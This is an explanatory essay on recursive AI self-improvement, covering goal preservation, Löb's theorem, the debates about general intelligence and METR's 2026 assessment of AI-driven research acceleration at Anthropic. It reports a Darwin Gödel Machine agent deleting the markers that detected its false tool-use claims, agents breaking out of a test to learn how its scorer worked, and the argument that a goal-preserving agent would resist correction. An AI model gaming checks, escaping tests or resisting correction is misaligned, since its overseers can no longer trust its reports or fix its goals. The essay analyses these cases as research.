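According to the theorem, if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every version of itself that it switches to will also choose optimally by the original utility function, at least in situations that actually arise. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal plan involves no self-modification, but his result did not rule out other optimal plans that did harm. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is realistic in this sense because it counts the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its present utility.

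Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds for one way of valuing the future and fails for two others. Everitt and colleagues also called it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. The theorem assumes an agent that plans perfectly and can predict what each modification will do. EURISKO put bugs into its own code because it could not predict this, and a program could damage its goal by the same kind of mistake, however strong its reasons to keep that goal.

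### Trusting a successor's proofs

A machine could rule out such mistakes by demanding proof. Suppose it acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a set of axioms and rules of inference called T. It considers building a faster successor that will follow the same rule and also use T. To approve the successor, the machine might reason like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
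2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

T cannot prove the second step, even though it looks harmless. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if any such theory T includes ordinary arithmetic and proves the sentence "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. Suppose T could prove that its own proofs are always right. It would then prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

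A consistent theory can therefore prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only if it can already prove the statement itself. If the successor might take any of a million actions, the machine has to prove each of them safe beforehand. That removes much of the point of building a successor that can find proofs its maker has not found.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves building agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

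A simple way round the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic with some facts about the machine, and let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom "whatever T₀ proves is true". T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and T₃ about T₂. A machine that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The sequence ends after these three successors, and each can prove less than its maker, although the aim was to improve. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods of avoiding the obstacle, but wrote that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles.

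Another approach does not require certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can build a successor because it thinks the successor's proofs are very probably right. Armstrong did not show that these agents would keep approving successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations.

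A program that is very likely to keep its goal through one rewrite may still lose it over many. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, and the risks are independent, the goal has a 37% chance of lasting through 100 rewrites. For a 99% chance after 100 rewrites, each one must have about a 99.99% chance of preserving the goal.

Löb's theorem blocks one way for a machine to prove that its successor will keep the same goal, but it does not imply that the goal will change. This obstacle has mattered little in practice so far, because the self-rewriting programs that people have built test their changes instead of proving them safe.

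### A check that the agent could switch off

In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine worked on tool-use hallucination, a fault in which a language model claims to have used a tool when it has not. For example, an agent may say that it ran software tests that it never ran. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the system developed some countermeasures of its own, such as flagging these false claims, but in other cases removed the markers used to detect them. Zhang and colleagues call this removal objective hacking, because the agent got a high score without solving the problem.

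Suppose an agent makes 20 false claims in 100 runs and the check finds all of them. Fixing the agent might cut the number to five, and the check would then report five. Removing the markers leaves all 20 false claims in place, but the check reports none. A system that keeps whichever version scores best will keep the agent without markers.

The fixed rules for choosing parents did not help, because the evidence for the score still passed through code that the agent could edit. EURISKO had the same weakness when its rule H59 credited itself with other rules' discoveries. One remedy is to have a separate program record each use of a tool, so that the agent's code never handles the evidence. Someone still has to notice when the score no longer measures what it should, as Lenat did for EURISKO. Ren and colleagues see EURISKO's dependence on its user as a sign that such programs need reliable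 internal checks, a problem that modern agents still have.

The case is good evidence that a fixed score is not safe from a program that can edit what the score depends on. It is weak evidence on the broader question of goal preservation, because the standard of success was the same before and after the change. It also does not show that the language model had the goal of raising the score, since the surrounding system would have kept a high-scoring agent even if the model had removed the markers by accident.

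Agents can also seek information about a score they have no access to. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents that broke out of a test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how its scorer worked.

### Changed goals, gamed measures and wrong goals

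Such failures have different causes and remedies, though people often describe them all as a machine "changing its goals". Omohundro's chess robot can illustrate them if we assume that it stores its win count in a memory register and that its owner wants it to play good chess.

| What goes wrong | What the robot does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It changes its goal | replaces "win games" with a goal that is always satisfied | judging changes by the present goal |
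| It games the measure | adds to the register without playing | protecting the register and whatever feeds it |
| It had the wrong goal from the start | wins as many games as it can by playing only beginners | stating the goal better, or being able to correct it |

Realistic valuing prevents only the failure in the top row. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out an agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. This would leave the utility function unchanged but give it false input.

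Omohundro proposed defining the goal as what people want to happen in the world, not as a large number in the register. This is good advice but hard to follow, because a machine gets information about the world only through its sensors and records, and someone has to specify how it should infer a real win from them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the utility function could take the agent's own actions into account, so that a win wouldn't count if the agent had tampered with the board.

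Whether a machine is gaming a measure or has the wrong goal depends on what its goal is. If the designers told the robot to make the register as large as possible, adding to it directly does what they asked and the mistake is theirs, but if the goal is to win games, the robot has failed to pursue it. With a language model, an investigator can often show that a score rose while what people wanted did not improve, and still be unable to tell which failure occurred, because nobody can find the model's goal just by reading its code.

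Goal preservation makes a wrong goal more dangerous. Even if people noticed the mistake in time, which Wiener had doubted, a realistic agent would resist correction, because pursuing the corrected goal would score badly by the mistaken one. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of the design they otherwise recommend. An agent meant to refine its utility function as it learns what people want would also prefer to stop learning, because keeping its current function is better, judged by that function, than changing it.

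Designers who want to be able to correct a machine therefore cannot rely on it to accept a correction unless its present goal includes accepting one. They can keep the goal in protected code, as Lenat did with part of EURISKO, and change it from outside. EURISKO could not get round the protection, but on Omohundro's argument a much more capable machine would have a reason to try and a better chance of succeeding.

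## Does self-improvement need a general learner?

A machine's goal matters most if the machine can redesign itself. In *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and its risks, described what he called a seed AI, a program built to understand its own design, change it, and get better at changing it. Its makers would have to develop it only until it could take over the work, rather than build a superhuman intelligence themselves.

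Yudkowsky did not expect a seed AI to be a universal learner. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007), he criticised AI researchers for seeking one simple principle of thought, and described human intelligence as a system of many interdependent parts. Some parts of a seed AI would be specialised for self-improvement. People have a visual cortex that finds edges and shapes, but no comparable area for computer code, so he proposed giving the machine one.

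An optimising compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions and removes wasted steps, can speed itself up only once. Suppose one takes ten minutes to compile its own source code, and the version it produces does the same job in six. Compiling the source again with the faster version gives the same six-minute program, because the set of optimisations has not changed, whereas a seed AI would have to find new ones.

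### One mind or many contributions

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Their posts later appeared as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a takeoff so fast that one project gets far ahead of all the others.

Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the design of a mind might be enough to start a machine improving itself. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet people have built cities and spacecraft. He also argued that earlier progress had never much changed the minds producing it. Engineers improved their tools for centuries with the same kind of brain, whereas a machine that redesigned its own thinking would apply each improvement to the mind working on the next one.

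He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads on average to k further improvements. If k is 0.9, a first batch of 100 leads to 90 more, then 81, and the total never exceeds 1,000. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round after the first produces more than 11,000 alone. The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, ran with k at about 1.0006, which was enough to double the reaction every couple of minutes. A small difference in the quality of a self-improving program could therefore determine whether its improvements die out or keep multiplying.

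Hanson expected rapid growth too, but across the whole economy. He had estimated that world output once doubled about every quarter of a million years, then about every thousand years after farming began, and about every 15 years after industry began. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to months or weeks. He saw no reason for this growth to happen inside one project, because he thought a capable mind depends on a vast stock of specialised knowledge and methods, and no single team can produce most of them. He expected teams that trade results to outpace one that worked alone.

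His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in California demonstrated the computer mouse, linked documents and shared screens in 1968. Engelbart deliberately built tools that would help his team build better tools. The tools were good, and other people later made fortunes from them. But Engelbart's laboratory did not gain a growing lead over everyone else, because better text editing speeds up only some of the work of making a better computer.

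Yudkowsky and Hanson both cited EURISKO in support of their views. Yudkowsky treated it as a self-improving program with k below 1, since its new heuristics did not lead to enough further heuristics to sustain the process. Lenat published too little about its results for anyone to estimate its k. Hanson took Lenat's later move to Cyc as a sign that EURISKO had too little knowledge. That move is evidence of what Lenat believed, but the programs that now have something like common knowledge mostly acquired it by training on text. Hanson was right that such programs would need a great deal of content, but he was too pessimistic about how much of it one learning method could acquire.

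The dispute resumed in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days and nearly five million games, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky noted that a fairly simple design had surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge without using any of it. Hanson replied that Go was one narrow task, and that success at it was little evidence of how many tools a broadly capable machine would need. AlphaGo Zero could also measure its success by the rules of Go, which determine the winner of every game, while few researchers have such a clear measure.

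### Chollet's case that intelligence is always specialised

François Chollet, a French AI researcher then at Google, argued against the idea of a self-improving general mind in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He started from the no-free-lunch theorem and concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems. A human brain is adapted to a human body and upbringing, and he doubted that one placed in an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days.

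Chollet concluded that improving the brain alone would soon stop helping. People think with language, books, instruments and institutions that earlier generations left them, and a very gifted person born 10,000 years ago could not have invented computing. On this view, civilisation is the system that designs better intelligence. No individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and he saw no reason why one machine would.

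Chollet's last argument was that recursive improvement already exists and doesn't look dramatic. Scientists use the results of science to do more science, and their number has grown enormously, but he judged that progress in most fields had stayed roughly linear, because later discoveries are harder to make and larger groups spend more of their time keeping up with each other.

Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem's average over all possible worlds matters little in the one we live in, which is full of regularities. Humans have walked on the Moon, although evolution did not select them for it. A mind can therefore be specialised for this universe, he argued, and still be far more general than a chimpanzee's. He cited AlphaGo Zero against the argument from upbringing, because it learned Go without teachers or a Go-playing civilisation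 around it.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about generality. If "specialised" covers any mind that would fail in a universe without patterns, it covers every possible mind, and calling a mind specialised is then no reason to expect slow progress. The AlphaGo Zero example is weaker, because a simulated board is a complete environment for learning Go and nothing comparable exists for chemistry or AI research.

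The historical argument holds up better than the theoretical one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took over 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. That supports Chollet's claim that each step gets harder. But the chips kept improving exponentially, so whether such progress counts as linear depends on what one measures. Yudkowsky replied that history shows what happens when the number of researchers rises and their brains stay the same, not when the researchers themselves get faster and better, which is the case in dispute.

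### Improvement without an improving agent

Yudkowsky and Chollet both assumed that self-improvement meant a single mind improving itself. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, dropped this assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI development consists of many separate tasks, and that narrow systems could automate them one at a time.

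One service might propose designs for neural networks, for instance, while a second predicts how well each design would train, a third cleans the data and a fourth makes the resulting program run faster on its chips. Each can work without information about the others and without any goal beyond its current task. People use the results to build better versions of all four services, which then do the next round of work more quickly. The technology improves recursively, although no program has redesigned itself.

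Drexler called the full range of such systems "comprehensive AI services". One of these services is developing new services, so the collection can cover any new task for which someone knows how to build or train a system, and no single service has to be general. He also thought this approach was safer, because developers can give each service a bounded task and limited resources, and can get the benefits without building a general agent with long-term goals.

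The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that can choose its own experiments, look up what it needs and decide when to stop will usually outperform one that waits for a person to make those choices. This creates a difficulty in Drexler's example, where somebody has to notice that the second service has started to predict badly because the first now proposes unfamiliar designs. People who do this become the slowest part of the loop, but a program that does it needs a broad grasp of the whole project and begins to look like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Branwen's argument shows that developers have a commercial reason to build such an agent, but not that recursive improvement requires one.

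### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument about whether general intelligence exists resumed in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview that there is no such thing, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but held that brains and large AI models are general in Turing's sense and could learn anything computable if they had enough time, memory and data.

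LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and supported his own usage with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries a 0 or a 1, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and a visual task that sorts them into two classes is one of 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions. At 32 bits for each of its 10^14 synapses, a brain's connections can be described in about 3.2 × 10^15 bits. A brain can therefore be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) states, so it could compute only a minute fraction of the possible functions.

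The arithmetic is right, but it applies to any physical learner. A typical function of only 300 binary inputs has no description much shorter than a table of 2^300 entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody has wanted a machine to learn such a table. The calculation shows that no physical learner is universal, but it leaves open how much one machine could learn of what people care about.

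Hassabis claimed too much in the other direction, since Putnam had proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. But Hassabis's distinction between general and universal is still the useful part of the exchange, because a learner can be general enough for a purpose without being universal.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv criticise "artificial general intelligence" as a goal, because people use the phrase inconsistently and usually measure it against human beings, who are not general. They propose instead a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people cannot. It would become good at each task by specialising.

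The proposal retreats less from generality than its title suggests. The finished skills would be narrow, but the system that acquires them would have to handle a very wide range of tasks, much as Wilkes wanted his generalised learning program to do. The proposal is more about how to organise such a system than whether to want one. For self-improvement, the relevant tasks are those of AI research itself, and by late 2026 there were measurements of how much of that work AI was speeding up.

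### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed of these is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the evaluation organisation METR published on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing used to train models, headcount, staff surveys and the amount of code each team produced. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any change was due to AI.

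To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on which models are counted. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it added newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October 2026, which means much of the evidence for the faster rate is very recent. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on an anonymous news site, gives two further figures that would be important if accurate.

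| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The earlier estimate for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny | 1.4 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

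Part of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 could come from the starting point. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, or the index understated it, a return to the normal rate would look like acceleration. METR lists a slow early period among the reasons it might have overestimated the change.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The index could rise faster for reasons other than AI. The most obvious is faster growth in training compute, but METR was confident that this had not happened. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and stressed how uncertain this was. In the example above, AI would account for about seven of the nine extra points a year, and the index would have risen by about 12 points a year without it. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

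Nobody ran the experiment that would settle the matter, in which some teams do the same research without AI. The estimate comes from putting several kinds of indirect evidence together. In July, METR (2026) had looked at one of them, Anthropic's statement that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives

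gain in output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The formula raises the increase in code to the power of coding's share of the work. All the models METR tried gave a gain above 2, but they assumed that a line of code was as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes three lines where a person wrote one, the gain is much smaller.

Staff gave far higher figures in informal polls on the company's messaging system, where users of the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and how fast one person works is different from how fast the company progresses.

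Speedups of twelve times and two times could both be roughly right. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the development process by a factor of 12 and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs and choosing what to try, unchanged. A job that took 100 days would then take just under 50 (45 + 55/12), so the whole process would be about twice as fast. Making the AI's part instant would save fewer than five more days, so any large further gain would have to come from the other 45%.

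Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. For now, people direct the research with AI's help.

The index is similarly limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and METR did not know how far the acceleration extends to messier ones. A model might improve twice as fast at fixing a bug that makes a test fail, but hardly any faster at deciding whether a research direction is worth six months. METR also gave reasons it might be underestimating the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had risen further and that the index had sometimes understated changes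 in real-world impact.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public can therefore see the benchmark trend and METR's conclusions, but little of the evidence linking them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

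He may be right about that, but readers still have to trust METR, and there is some reason to. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models, and it has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

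This record makes it unlikely that METR just told Anthropic what it wanted to hear, but it does little to rule out honest mistakes. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about them.

### OpenAI's rating

OpenAI has rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement. The company classifies dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model rates High if its effect on OpenAI's researchers, compared with what they could do in 2024, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

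The definition therefore describes help for human researchers, which fits what METR found at Anthropic. The next level up, Critical, concerns recursive self-improvement. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. METR's estimate of a speedup of about two, which is for a different company and starting date, is well short of a factor of five.

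The rating is also OpenAI's judgement of its own product, so it is better evidence that the company takes the possibility seriously than that its research has sped up by any particular amount.

### Where answers can be checked

A July 2026 review of about 1,250 papers found self-improvement mostly in fields where a machine can check the answers. Programming and mathematics are the main examples, because a program passes or fails its tests and software can verify a formal proof line by line.

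In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such a check to train a language model. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question in a set with known answers. They kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. When the model failed, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model reached 72.5%, compared with 60% for the same model trained only on the answers. A model about 30 times larger had previously scored about the same.

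Without the check, the gain can disappear. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after a second, because it replaced correct answers with wrong ones. When the researchers used the true answers to decide when it should stop revising, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures don't describe current systems. But the comparison still shows that a learner that keeps its best attempts needs a way to identify them.

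Programs can check some AI research automatically. Researchers can measure within days whether a change makes training 5% cheaper, so such changes are a good target for the methods that have worked so far. It may take years to find out whether a new safety technique will still work for much more capable models, and no program can grade it in advance. Self-improvement that depends on automatic checks could therefore speed up capability work much more than safety work.

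### Whether the feedback sustains itself

METR compared two periods and found that progress rose from 10 points a year to 19. Two rates alone are not enough to tell whether progress will keep accelerating. It could stay at 19 points a year, climb to 30 or 40, or fall back towards 10. As with Good's intelligence explosion, the outcome depends on whether each gain speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

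Davidson and Houlden (2025) put this condition into a single number in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They consider a stage at which AI does all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of the total requires twice as much work as the one before, but better software does the work 2^r times as fast. The time for each doubling is therefore multiplied by

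2/2^r = 2^(1−r)

If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long and progress slows, even though AI is doing all the work. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for r at the start was 1.2, but they thought it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both outcomes. They also thought r would fall as software approached its limits.

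METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns, or of a shortage of ideas, computing or data that would stop progress within 12 months, which counts in favour of further acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in its final view. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reads METR's report as consistent with full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation. The evidence does not rule this out, but the extrapolation assumes that AI will soon take over the work people still do, and it had not done so when METR took its measurements.

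### Which positions the evidence favours

The evidence counts most clearly against the belief that machines must become universal learners before they can speed up their own development. Anthropic's models are not universal learners, yet they appear to have made a substantial difference. This also refutes one step in Chollet's argument. He and LeCun are right that every working intelligence is specialised to some extent, but a system specialised in a broad range of human tasks can evidently help to build its successor. Chollet's historical argument, that each step gets harder and that the slowest part of the process sets the pace, has not been refuted. A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company are about what we would expect if it were right.

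Anthropic's progress comes from people and programs working on many separate tasks, largely as Drexler described, and no single agent has rewritten itself into something better. But Drexler expected the programs to be a collection of narrow services, whereas the company's staff use the same few broadly trained models for very different jobs.

The same fact counts against Hanson, who expected broad ability to come from many specialists trading their work. He was closer to the truth about scale, since the leading systems come from companies with enormous computing budgets and use a large amount of human writing. Yudkowsky was right that a few general methods could achieve a great deal, but no small team with a deep insight has overtaken everyone else. We can't yet tell which of them is right about whether one project will pull ahead, because METR looked inside only one company.

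Self-improvement may still need a more modest kind of generality. AI research depends on choosing questions, noticing that a measure has stopped being useful and judging unfamiliar results, all of which are hard to specify and grade. If these tasks take as large a share of the time as in the example above, narrow systems can't make the whole process much more than twice as fast, however much they speed up the rest. To go much further, AI would have to learn to do these tasks too, or developers would have to find ways to need less of them.
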